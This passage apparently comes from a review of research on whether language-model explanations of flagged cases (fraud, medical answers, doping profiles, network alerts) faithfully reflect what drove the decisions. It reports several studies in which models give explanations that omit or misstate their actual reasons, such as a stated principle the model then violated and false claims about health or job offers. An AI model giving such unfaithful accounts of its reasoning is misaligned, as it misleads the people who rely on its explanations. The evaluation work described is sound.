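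Names may affect the decisions too. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, studied loans in more detail. All three language models in that study treated a higher interest rate as a sign that the borrower would default, as most people would expect, while LightGBM, which had learned from the loan data, treated it as a sign of repayment. If general knowledge shapes both a model's decisions and its explanations, the two will often agree. They did not always agree in this study. Gemma's explanation was that more debt relative to income made repayment less likely, but its SHAP values showed the opposite for borrowers with high debt.

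Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, found further signs that models describe the world when a tester wants them to describe how they make decisions. They asked models to rank the features in a table, then compared each ranking with one based on how strongly the features were associated with the outcome in the data and another based on how much the model's accuracy fell without them. On a set of diabetes records, GPT-4.1 mini's stated ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking by association but −0.10 with the ranking by lost accuracy. A smaller DeepSeek model showed the opposite pattern, with correlations of −0.29 and 0.95.

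The wording of the question may again explain some of the mismatch. The prompt asked which features mattered for predicting the outcome, so a ranking based on the data was a reasonable answer. Loss of accuracy is also an imperfect measure of reliance. If a model relies heavily on a misleading feature, removing it makes the model more accurate, which puts the feature at the bottom of a ranking by accuracy loss.

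One could test the hypothesis directly by hiding or shuffling the names and checking whether the explanations change. *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (2026) used this method on a related task, choosing which features another predictor should use. Meaningful names greatly improved the choices of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model when the aim was to predict a number, but the effects were smaller and less consistent for classification. The model clearly uses information in the names, but how much they distort its explanations of flagged cases is still unknown.

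### Asking what would change the verdict

An analyst might also ask a model what change to a payment would have stopped the model from flagging it. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models this kind of question about their predictions of income, house prices and heart disease, each based on two to four features. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could run a model on all of them and find exactly where its prediction changed.

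When the researchers asked for any change that would reverse the decision, the models usually gave one that worked but was much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time when asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most suggestions were too small to work. In the income task, the share that reversed the decision fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest effective change in more than 32% of cases on any task.

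The researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, Llama 3.3, and 91% of its unsuccessful suggestions failed every time, so inconsistent verdicts don't explain these failures. If such a model's explanation was that it would have ignored a payment with nine new payees instead of 14, a bank would have to run the altered payment through the model to check.

### Reasons for medical answers

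Medical exam questions let researchers test explanations of individual cases, although answering them is very different from monitoring patients. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compared how much each fact in a question affected a model's answers with how often the model's explanations cited that fact. A second language model wrote versions of each question that each left out one fact, and the model under test answered every version 50 times. The repeated answers can reveal a change in an answer's probability even if the most common answer stays the same.

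The faithfulness score is the correlation between each fact's effect and how often the explanations cite it. On 30 questions, it was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With so few questions, the 90% intervals are wide, running from 0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude. The explanations were probably somewhat informative, but the scores are too uncertain to conclude that GPT-3.5, the older model, was more faithful.

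One question concerned a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Removing her mental state on arrival at the hospital from the question changed Claude's choice of treatment more than removing any other fact, but Claude never mentioned this fact in its explanations. It almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had less than a third of the effect.

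*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) used a simpler test on a larger set of 150 questions. Six models each cited five key concepts for their answers. The researchers deleted the concepts from the question one at a time and counted a concept as necessary if the answer changed. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts were necessary. The share was 21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones, which Bolla and colleagues take as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards.

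Redundant evidence is at least as good an explanation. A patient with a common illness often has several signs of it, so deleting any one may leave the diagnosis unchanged. Incorrect answers are more likely when there is little evidence or the model is unsure, and a small edit can then easily change the answer. Consistent with this, the more often a model repeated the same answer to a question, the fewer of its cited concepts were necessary.

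Bolla and colleagues also paraphrased the questions without deliberately changing any facts, which provides the control for wording that a deletion test needs. Setting the two results side by side gives a different picture of the 23.3%:

| Model | Answer changed after deleting a cited concept | Answer changed after a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion-parameter version | 33% | 14% |
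| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

For DeepSeek and MedGemma, deleting a cited concept had more than twice the effect of a paraphrase, so their explanations probably named some facts that affected their answers. For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, a paraphrase changed the answer at least as often as a deletion. The deletion test therefore shows little about those three models, although the comparison is inexact because a paraphrase alters more of the text than a deletion.

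Some deletions are also hard to interpret. In the researchers' worked example, one of the cited concepts is DiGeorge syndrome, a diagnosis that the model inferred. Their summary of the case doesn't mention it, so it is unclear what they removed to test that concept.

The most obvious money mules have many warning signs, so a bank would test the explanation more fairly by deleting all the stated reasons from the input together. If those were the main reasons for the flag, it should then usually disappear.

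### Using explanations to predict decisions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object to changing one factor at a time because it misses combinations of factors and can create impossible patients. They instead test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will decide about similar real cases. Their experiment has four steps:

1. A model gives a verdict on one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains it.
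2. The researchers pick another real case that differs in at most two features.
3. A second language model, the predictor, sees the original case and verdict and predicts the first model's verdict on the other case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model judges the other case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

They then calculate what share of the predictor's errors the explanations correct, after subtracting any new errors they cause:

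$$\text{Gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or one third.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations helped, with gains ranging from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the errors. The average gain was highest for predicting diabetes, at 43%, and lowest for moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars, at 6%.

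In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, contrary to that principle. Explanations misled all five predictors in roughly 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models and up to 15% for the smallest.

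To test whether the models had special knowledge of their own decisions, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same verdict. The substitutes produced gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations did better in all five model families, which is some evidence of such knowledge. But another capable model could supply the information behind about nine tenths of the benefit without access to the first model's reasoning.

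### How both findings can hold

An explanation can be useful and still leave out an important reason. In the hypothetical test above, the model named the new payees, the money passing through and night activity, but not how new the account was. A reader could correctly infer that the model would be less likely to flag a similar payment to an established payee. But the reader would have no reason to expect an older account alone to make a difference, even though the model would then flag the payment in only half of its runs. The correct inference would count in favour of the explanation in Mayne, Kang and colleagues' experiment, and the missing factor would count against it in BNY's.

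The two studies also compare explanations with different standards. Mayne, Kang and colleagues measure how much an explanation improves on having none, and even the best models leave about two thirds of the predictor's errors uncorrected. Pawar and colleagues measure how far an explanation falls short of naming the three strongest factors, and they find both strong general agreement and frequent omissions for individual clients.

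General knowledge could produce the same mixture. If a model's decisions and explanations both reflect the usual meaning of "debt" or "blood pressure", its explanations will predict most of its decisions, even if the model has no information about how it makes them. The explanations would be least reliable where the model decides in an unexpected way, which is where an investigator most needs an accurate one. The small advantage of models' own explanations over substitutes fits this account but doesn't prove it.

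Differences between models explain only some of the disagreement. The bankruptcy and licence experiments used small models, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that the smallest models gave the least helpful explanations. But much stronger models omitted important factors in BNY's tests.

A bank would need to make some changes to the prediction test before using it on rare anomalies. Mayne, Kang and colleagues made sure their comparison cases included a mix of outcomes. In a random sample of payments, a predictor that always guessed "not flagged" would almost always be right, so even an excellent explanation could hardly improve its accuracy. The bank could instead pair each flagged payment with similar ones close to the threshold, about half of which the model also flags.

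## Experiments that vary the prompt

Rewording a prompt takes almost no effort, so it is usually the first thing a bank or hospital tries when explanations disappoint. Testing whether the new prompt works is harder, because when the language model both flags payments and explains them, the prompt can change which payments it flags as well as what it writes about them. If a separate detector has already scored a payment, the prompt can change only the text.

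Mixing up these effects can make a prompt look better than it is. Suppose a language model flags 60 payments, and 30 of its explanations (50%) are faithful. With a new prompt it flags 40 payments, and 28 of its explanations (70%) are faithful. The new prompt may not have improved a single explanation. The share would rise by the same amount if the model only stopped flagging 20 doubtful payments, 18 of which had unfaithful explanations. Comparing only the payments that the model flags with both prompts would avoid most of this problem.

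### Prompts that change the verdict

In *AD-LLM*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2024) gave three language models news articles, film reviews and text messages, and treated one category in each dataset, such as spam, as the anomaly. The models returned an explanation followed by an anomaly score. When the researchers asked for the score first, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave every text a score of 0. The change didn't affect GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers attributed to those models' much larger size.

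A bank that used the small model with the score first would have flagged nothing. The order could also affect the faithfulness of the explanations, which Yang and colleagues did not test. All three models date from 2024, so the result is mainly a warning to organisations that run small models on their own computers.

The researchers also compared prompts that named only the normal categories with prompts that named the anomalous category as well. The table gives the probability that a random anomaly receives a higher score than a random normal text, with ties counting as half. A model that scored every text 0 would get 0.50.

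| | *New York Times* articles | Text messages | AG News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, anomaly unnamed | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1, anomaly named | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o, anomaly unnamed | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o, anomaly named | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3, anomaly unnamed | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3, anomaly named | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The gains are large for the *New York Times* articles, where the anomaly was food and the prompt listed 23 normal topics. Without being told that food is the anomaly, a model could reasonably classify a restaurant review as travel or style. Naming the anomaly makes the task much easier, but a bank, for example, could name only the kinds of fraud it already knows about.

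Adding a description of each category had mixed effects. It raised Llama's result for film reviews from 0.74 to 0.90 when the prompt named only the normal category, but lowered its result for *New York Times* articles from 0.88 to 0.79 when the prompt named food.

Prompts also affected how often Llama failed to give a usable answer, sometimes because it repeated a sentence until it reached the length limit. Naming the anomaly reduced these failures from 552 to 48 on AG News but increased them from 299 to 898 on the *New York Times* articles, out of 19,227. The scores in the table exclude these failures, so they somewhat overstate Llama's reliability.

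### Expert rules and worked examples

A prompt can also include knowledge that an engineer would use. *Large Language Models can Deliver Accurate and Interpretable Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LLMAD, which uses GPT-4 to look for anomalies in measurements such as website traffic and server load. The prompt contains rules for judging anomalies, definitions of eight anomaly types, three alarm levels, and similar stretches of past data as examples. It also tells GPT-4 to look at the overall trend, then look for local deviations, and then reconsider each suspected anomaly. The researchers modelled these steps on an engineer's reasoning.

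Removing parts of the prompt showed how much each contributed to detection. The table gives F1 scores:

| Prompt | Web services | Business monitoring | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.716 | 0.843 | 0.724 |
| Without alarm levels | 0.696 | 0.810 | 0.700 |
| Without anomaly types | 0.565 | 0.775 | 0.643 |
| Without worked examples | 0.512 | 0.711 | 0.574 |
| Without judgement rules | 0.423 | 0.652 | 0.555 |

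The rules mattered most. This is encouraging for organisations with little labelled data, because an expert can write a few rules far more quickly than label thousands of cases. The choice of examples mattered too. With four anomalous examples and one normal one, F1 for web services was 0.716 when LLMAD retrieved examples similar to the new data, and 0.547 when it used the same examples every time. These scores overstate the system's performance because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results, but that should affect the comparisons between prompts less.

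The evidence about LLMAD's explanations is weaker. Five engineers rated explanations of about 100 anomalies for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations from the prompt with three expert steps averaged 4.06, compared with 3.58 for those from a prompt that asked GPT-4 to think step by step, and all five engineers rated the former higher on average. But GPT-4 was also the detector, so the engineers may have preferred these explanations partly because the verdicts were better.

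Liu and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness, and their prompt makes it particularly hard to judge from the explanation alone. The prompt asks GPT-4 to consider the trend, then local deviations, then take a second look, so GPT-4 will probably describe these steps in that order. The explanation resembles an engineer's reasoning whether or not those steps determined the verdict.

Cherkaoui (2025), in *Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection and Explanation*, a master's thesis written at MIT, measured detection and explanation separately. The thesis used a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on artificial series with planted anomalies such as spikes, gradual drifts and changes in variance. A language model then read each explanation and assigned it to an anomaly type, and the thesis counted how often this matched the planted type. When Mistral had to find and explain the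 anomalies in one reply, the results were:

| Prompt | Detection (F1) | Explanations with the correct type |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 0.090 | 17.0% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.051 | 9.5% |
| With an example of normal data | 0.192 | 11.5% |
| With both | 0.189 | 10.8% |

The example of normal data doubled the detection score but did not improve the explanations. It was less reliable on real data. It raised F1 on four of the seven real datasets, including from 0.185 to 0.363 on one set of NASA measurements, but lowered it on two and left one at zero.

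Splitting the work into two prompts, one to find anomalies and one to explain them, gave 9.0% to 11.5% correct explanations, below the roughly 14% expected from choosing among the seven types at random. The figure improved most, to 30.2%, when Cherkaoui told the model where the anomalies were. Its explanations then at least concerned the right part of the series.

The measure covers only whether an explanation gets the type right, not anything else useful in it. Even so, the thesis gives good reason not to assume that a prompt that improves detection will also improve the explanations.

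### Fixed names for reasons

Pawar and colleagues at BNY compared 13 prompt formats to choose one for testing whether language models name the factors that affect their decisions. All the formats asked for three ranked reasons. They differed in how the reasons were marked (numbers, letters or bullets), in tone (neutral, assertive, analytical or Socratic) and in the form of the reply (plain text, JSON or a step-by-step answer). Three formats told the model how the researchers would evaluate its reasons. Twelve had the model describe the reasons in its own words, while the thirteenth required it to choose them from a fixed list of names.

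To compare the fixed list with an otherwise matching prompt, the researchers put the same case to the model again and measured *positional instability*:

$$\text{instability} = \frac{\text{number of the three positions whose text changed}}{3}$$

Suppose a model's reasons for choosing a financial adviser are "high net worth", "close to retirement" and "wants ethical investments". When the researchers ask again, it gives "substantial wealth", "nearing retirement" and "interest in ethical investing". The instability is 1, the maximum, although only the wording has changed. If the model had to choose its reasons from a fixed list, the instability would be 0. If it then swapped its first two reasons, the instability would be 2/3, because two of the three positions would have changed.

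The fixed list reduced average instability from 0.929 to 0.235 when the models chose advisers and from 0.858 to 0.240 when they rated risky prompts. Some, perhaps most, of this drop comes from no longer counting paraphrases as changes. To find out how much, the researchers could have had another language model match each free-text reason to a name on the list before comparing the answers. The remaining instability is considerable, since 0.235 means that an average of about 0.7 out of three positions changed each time.

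A fixed list of factors is still useful, because a tester who wants to delete a factor has to know which one the explanation refers to. But the model can't give a reason that isn't on the list. If it flags a payment because of the combination of a new account and many new payees, a list of single features forces it to name the two as separate reasons.

### Stable explanations with changing reasons

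A model that gave a burst of new payees as the reason for every flag would be perfectly stable, but its explanation would be unfaithful whenever it had flagged a payment for a different reason.

In a less extreme case from BNY's adviser task, GPT-5.4 gave very similar explanations at its four levels of reasoning effort. The overlap between the factors it named at different levels averaged 0.827 on a scale from 0 to 1, and agreement on the order of the shared factors averaged 0.936. Its explanations seem to reflect a consistent view of which client details matter, but the stated order matched the factors' measured effects on its choices only loosely.

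The basis of a decision can also change while the decision and explanation stay the same. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied this by dividing a model's score for an answer into *interactions*. An interaction is what a group of words contributes together, beyond the contributions of the smaller groups within it. For a group $S$, it is

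$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(S')$$

where $v(S')$ is the score when the model sees only the words in $S'$.

The same formula works for the hypothetical two-feature detector that illustrated SHAP values. Its expected score was 0.05 with neither feature known, 0.15 with only the new account known, 0.25 with only same-day forwarding known, and 0.85 with both. The new account therefore contributes 0.10 by itself, forwarding contributes 0.20, and the pair contributes

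$$0.85 - 0.15 - 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.50$$

SHAP divides the 0.50 equally between the two features, which gives 0.35 for the new account and 0.45 for forwarding.

Suppose the detector is a language model, and changing the prompt's layout changes these three contributions to 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10. The score is still 0.85, but the SHAP values become 0.55 for the new account and 0.25 for forwarding. An explanation that gives forwarding as the main reason would be right with the old layout but wrong with the new one.

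Qin and colleagues found changes of this kind in open models that answered multiple-choice questions. They made tiny edits to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" in capitals. When the answer changed, about half of the important interactions switched between supporting and opposing the correct answer. When the answer stayed the same, most of the important interactions still made that switch, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

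Some of this may be amplified noise. An interaction among four words combines 16 scores, so if each score varied slightly and independently, the interaction would vary four times as much as a single score. This would fit the finding that interactions among many words were the least stable. The researchers also found that larger models, fine-tuned models and prompts with worked examples were less sensitive, so a bank could reduce the problem by choosing its model and examples carefully.

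An explanation that changes when the prompt is reworded may still be faithful. If the new wording makes the model rely more on the new account, a faithful explanation should change too. A tester therefore has to repeat the deletion tests with each wording and compare the explanation with the results for that wording. Measuring only how much the text changes would penalise explanations that correctly reflect a change in what the model relies on.

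### Changing the evidence in the prompt

An experiment with simulated rescue robots shows the clearest effect of a prompt on faithfulness. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a language model explains the moves of robots that follow rules the researchers wrote. Under the "search" rules, the robots explore every room before they clear rubble or help victims. Under the "rescue" rules, they deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them.

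The researchers trained a decision tree to imitate each robot. For each move, they gave GPT-4 either the tree's path, meaning the sequence of checks that led to the move, or a sample of the robot's past situations and moves, or neither. The hardest test used moves that would make sense under both sets of rules. A human expert judged whether each of 20 explanations identified the strategy the robot was following:

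| Information about the robot | "Search" identified | "Rescue" identified |
|---|---|---|
| Path through the decision tree | 90% | 90% |
| Sample of past moves | 0% | 60% |
| None | 0% | 70% |

Without the path, GPT-4 usually assumed that the robot was trying to rescue people, a sensible guess for a rescue robot. The guess was often right when the robot followed the rescue rules and always wrong when it followed the search rules. Because the researchers wrote the rules, this part of the test measures faithfulness to the robot's actual strategy. However, the rules were simple enough for a decision tree to imitate well, and a bank's fraud detector may be too complex for that.

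Changing the format of the same prompt had little effect on how its explanations ranked. Zhang and colleagues tried two standard formatting changes, generated new explanations from the decision path, and asked GPT-4o to rank them against explanations from the other two methods. For a robot following the search rules, one altered format still produced the top-ranked explanation in 44% to 81% of cases, depending on the language model and the criterion, compared with 33% expected by chance. Ranking is a coarse measure, because an explanation can get somewhat worse and still beat much weaker ones. But these results suggest that leaving out the decision path is a much bigger problem than changing the prompt's format.

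Adding information to the prompt can also do harm. Van den Bulck and colleagues, whose work on sign errors was discussed earlier, varied whether the prompt included attributes such as sex, age, race and health. Their detectors had not used these attributes, and the researchers stated this in the prompt. For each unfavourable decision, they generated one text with the person's real attributes, one without them, and others with one attribute changed.

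In the school data, GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of texts about students in poorer health and 2% of texts about healthier students. Nearly half of these mentions claimed that health affected the outcome. When the researchers relabelled the healthier students as being in bad health, the share of their texts mentioning health rose from 2% to 44%. The detector's decisions and SHAP values did not change, so the new label alone led the model to give a false reason.

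Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to race differently. In the law school data, it told 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants that attributes such as race had played no part in the decision. These disclaimers were true, but they took up part of the 250-word limit. Claude always named the top three features, but texts with a disclaimer mentioned only 11% of the other features, compared with 24% for texts without one.

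Leaving the protected attributes out of the prompt removed most of these effects but made the weakest model, GPT-4o mini, misreport employees' data more often. The model sometimes replaced a person's real value with the most common value among successful employees and based its explanation on the wrong value. For example, it told employees who had outside job offers that they had received few. It made such substitutions in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included the protected attributes and in 20 of 38 when it did not. The share of correct values in texts about women fell from 95.6% to 84.2%. It isn't clear why omitting attributes such as sex increased these errors. The researchers used one prompt template and generated one text for each version, so a different template might give another result.

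Expert domain knowledge is a more promising addition. Padín-Torrente, Carneiro-Diaz and Ortega-Fernandez (2026), in *Toward Human-Centered Explainability*, built a system that explains security alerts on a company network. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce ordinary data and makes larger errors on unusual data. A locally run language model receives the detector's output and SHAP values, together with context that a human expert has validated. Since the detector has already made its decision, the added context can affect only the explanation.

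A judge model graded the explanations against a rubric. Padín-Torrente and colleagues found that the smaller models improved significantly as they received more of this context, which narrowed the gap with larger models while using much less computing power. This finding matters for a hospital or bank that can't send its data to an outside provider. But a judge model may give an explanation a higher score because it sounds knowledgeable, and an overall quality score doesn't show whether the context made the text more faithful to the detector.

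The evaluation could also have missed a serious risk, because Padín-Torrente and colleagues tested the system on records of attacks, where expert context about attacks would usually be relevant. On a real network, many alerts are false alarms. If the detector flags a large overnight backup, context about data theft could lead the model to write a convincing account of a theft that never happened. A test that included false alarms would show how often the expert context misleads the model.

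### Instructions, evidence and checks

Asking a model to examine its own reasons more carefully seems to do little for faithfulness. Pawar and colleagues tried four such prompts, which asked the model to imagine how its decision would change with different inputs, break the decision into parts before ranking the reasons, combine several attempts, or criticise and revise its first answer. None consistently improved the match between the model's ranking of the factors and their measured effects.

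Instructions work better when the explainer has a record of the evidence behind the decision. In *How good is my story?*, a detailed prompt produced far fewer errors about the direction of a feature's effect than a short prompt with the same SHAP values. An explainer can follow an instruction to report each feature's direction if the prompt includes it. A model that explains its own decision has no such record, so asking it to be accurate gives it no new information.

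An engineer who wants more faithful explanations should therefore first decide what evidence to give the explainer, and then write precise instructions for reporting it. A fixed list of names makes explanations easier to compare and test. Expert reasoning steps and worked examples can greatly improve detection, and engineers found explanations with expert steps more useful, but LLMAD and the MIT thesis provide no evidence that either addition makes explanations more faithful. The engineer should spend the least effort on layout and tone, except with small models, where a change as simple as asking for the score first can ruin detection.

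Some errors need to be caught by a program, because instructions don't reliably prevent them and readers may not notice them. GPT-4o mini blamed students' health even though the prompt stated that the detector had not used health data. In the robot study, 29 participants marked the statements they thought were false, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant relation between these marks and the actual errors.

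A program could remove unused attributes from the record before it reaches the language model. It could also compare every value in the generated text with the record, which would catch GPT-4o mini's false statements about job offers regardless of the prompt. It could discard a text that reverses the direction of a SHAP value, much as Klymenko's program discards replies that name the wrong cause. A bank that wants to assure applicants that race played no part could add the same sentence to every letter, outside the language model's word limit. Race labels would then not affect who receives the assurance or how much explanation they get.

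These checks require a record from a separate detector. To check a self-explanation, the bank still has to change the input and rerun the model, and repeat that test whenever someone edits the prompt.

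## Expert ratings and the cost of expert labels

A program can check whether a text repeats its evidence record correctly, but not whether a sudden change in an athlete's hormones points to doping, illness or a swapped urine sample, because that takes knowledge of the field. Experts can supply this knowledge by grading the texts that a language model writes, or by writing explanations themselves for researchers to use as references or training data. Both take time that experts at a bank or hospital need for other work, so researchers have looked for ways to use fewer expert labels or to replace the experts with a judge model.

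### Training on a few expert explanations

*INCLAIR* (Rahman and Maass, 2026) describes a system designed for this shortage. Rahman and Maass tested its explanations on profiles that track the steroids in a person's urine over time, which anti-doping authorities use to monitor athletes. A break in the profile can mean that the athlete took steroids or swapped the sample. *Anomaly Detection in Longitudinal Clinical Profile* (Rahman, 2025) describes swapping as replacing the sample with another person's or with a stored clean one. A DNA test can reveal another person's urine, but it costs too much to run on every suspicious profile.

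The steroid data cover 29,710 people, with 3 to 20 samples each. INCLAIR's detector, a neural network, scores groups of five samples from the same person, so a person with 20 samples has 15,504 groups. Each sample appears in only a quarter of these groups. Averaging all the scores could hide a single odd sample, so the detector averages only the highest ones. At a threshold that cleared 95% of normal profiles, it caught 90% of the anomalous ones. If nearly all 29,710 people were clean, this threshold would produce about 1,500 false alarms. A good explanation could help someone decide which profiles to send for a DNA test.

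Rahman and Maass build the explainer in four steps:

1. **Ranking.** Eleven open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, six of them biomedical, work in pairs. One model sees some expert explanations as examples and explains new profiles. The other model sees those new texts as its examples and explains the profiles that the experts had already explained. A rubric score compares its texts with the experts' texts.
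2. **Elimination.** Two models explain the same profiles, and a third judges whether each text has the facts, the timing and the steroids right and whether a reader could act on it. The lowest-ranked model drops out after each round. The winner was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.
3. **Audit.** The winner explains profiles that no expert has explained. The audit splits each text into claims about a particular sample, steroid, direction and number. It rejects claims that the profile doesn't support, that contradict the detector's attribution or that add clinical facts nobody observed.
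4. **Fine-tuning.** The winner trains on the expert explanations and the audited synthetic ones, with less weight on the synthetic ones.

Suppose a synthetic explanation attributes a rise in testosterone from 20 to 90 in the seventh sample to doping. The audit can check the steroid, the sample, the direction and both numbers, but not whether doping was the cause. A model's explanations could therefore pass the audit and still train it on a wrong interpretation.

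Rahman and Maass give a limit on how much the remaining unsupported claims can bias the training:

$$\text{bias} \le \frac{w_s N_s}{w_e N_e + w_s N_s}\,\rho$$

Here $N_e$ and $N_s$ are the numbers of expert and synthetic explanations, $w_e$ and $w_s$ are their weights, and $\rho$ is the share of accepted synthetic explanations that still contain an unsupported claim. With 50 expert explanations at a weight of 1, 1,000 synthetic ones at a weight of 0.1, and unsupported claims in 6% of the synthetic ones, the limit is 4%. With equal weights, it would be 5.7%. Rahman and Maass give no value for $\rho$, so anyone using the formula has to estimate it by checking a sample of the accepted synthetic explanations.

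They also don't report how many expert explanations they had, only that there were far fewer than there were profiles. They announce one experiment that varies this number and another that fine-tunes on the expert explanations alone, but publish neither result. Their ablations test only the detector. For example, averaging only the highest scores instead of all of them raised the share of anomalies caught from 70% to 84% when the threshold was set to classify 98% of normal profiles as normal. The paper therefore doesn't show how much the expert explanations, the elimination rounds or the audit improved the text.

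In an earlier paper from the same group, *Incorporating Metabolic Information into LLMs for Anomaly Detection in Clinical Time-Series*, Rahman, Liu and Maass (2024) put information about metabolic pathways into the prompt to help language models find anomalies. Their method needed no expert explanations of individual profiles, and the same pathway information can serve every athlete.

### Similarity to an expert's text

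INCLAIR's explanations resembled the experts' explanations more closely than those of any other model. The table compares them with the best biomedical model on each measure, and INCLAIR also beat the five general-purpose models:

| Measure | INCLAIR | Best biomedical model |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 20.8% | 9.3% |
| ROUGE-1 | 53.6% | 41.1% |
| ROUGE-2 | 23.7% | 12.8% |
| BERTScore F1 | 73.5% | 63.4% |

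BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short phrases that two texts share. BERTScore uses a language model to compare their meaning. None of them checks the text against the steroid profile or the detector.

ROUGE-1 can score a false explanation higher than a correct one. If an expert writes "Testosterone rose sharply in sample six", the false text "Testosterone fell sharply in sample six" scores 83% because it shares five of its six words. The correct text "The sixth sample shows a steep increase in testosterone" scores 40%. BERTScore handles paraphrases better, but it can also miss a reversed direction because "rose" and "fell" appear in similar contexts.

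Experts' styles differ as well. For *An Annotated Corpus of Textual Explanations for Clinical Decision Support* (2022), Roller, Burchardt and colleagues asked eight physicians to estimate risks for kidney transplant patients and justify each estimate. One physician's justifications averaged about 9 words and another's about 28. A model that imitated one of them perfectly would score poorly against the other. INCLAIR's model was trained on explanations by the same experts who wrote the reference texts, so some of its lead may come from matching their vocabulary and format.

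Rahman and Maass also tested INCLAIR on 29 profiles with confirmed outcomes. It cleared all 22 clean profiles and caught both sample swaps but just three of the five doping cases, for 27 correct decisions. A detector that cleared every profile would get 22 right. With only five doping cases, the true detection rate for doping could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

The case study tests the detector but gives no results for the explanations, even though Rahman and Maass promise in the abstract to compare both with expert assessments. They also don't describe how anyone confirmed the five cases labeled as doping. DNA alone can't confirm steroid use, because it only shows whose urine is in the bottle.

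### How many expert reports are enough?

A small expert set can make a mediocre model look like the best one. To limit this risk, Rahman and Maass use a standard result from statistics. Suppose $M$ models each explain the same $N$ profiles, and experts' reports allow someone to give each text a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (useless). A model's average loss on these profiles is an estimate of its average loss on all similar profiles. The probability that this estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$ for at least one of the models is at most

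$$2M e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

For a single model, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. With $M$ models there are $M$ opportunities for a bad estimate, and adding their probabilities gives the formula. To keep the total risk below $\delta$, one needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For six models, a tolerance of 0.1 and a risk of 5%, this is $\ln(240)/0.02$, or 275 expert reports after rounding up. The table gives the number for other choices at the same risk:

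| Candidates | Tolerance 0.1 | Tolerance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 738 |
| 6 | 275 | 1,097 |
| 11 | 305 | 1,218 |
| 110 | 420 | 1,678 |

INCLAIR had 11 candidates, but it ranks each model by its best score with any of ten partners, so it arguably chose among 110 pairs. Doubling the number of candidates requires only about 35 more reports at a tolerance of 0.1. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of reports required.

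These figures are worst-case guarantees, and a hospital might need far fewer reports. Hoeffding's inequality holds even if every loss is either 0 or 1, but most explanations from similar models probably get middling grades. If the losses had a standard deviation of 0.2, a normal approximation would give about 30 reports for six models instead of 275. The formula also doesn't take into account that all the models explain the same profiles. An unusually hard set of profiles raises every model's loss, so the differences between models can be estimated more accurately than the losses themselves. If one model writes much better texts than the rest, a couple of dozen reports may be enough to identify it.

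The guarantee has other limits. If every estimate is within 0.1 of the true loss, the chosen model can still be 0.2 worse than the best one, because the estimate may be 0.1 too low for the chosen model and 0.1 too high for the best. The reports must also be a random sample of the cases the system will later handle. If experts explained only the most obvious doping cases, 275 reports would provide little information about subtle ones. INCLAIR's ranking doesn't strictly meet the conditions either, because the expert explanations used as the reference also shape the examples in the prompts.

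The formula applies only to choosing between finished models. It doesn't estimate how many expert explanations a model needs for fine-tuning. Finding that number for INCLAIR would require the experiment that Rahman and Maass announced but didn't report.

### When specialists disagree

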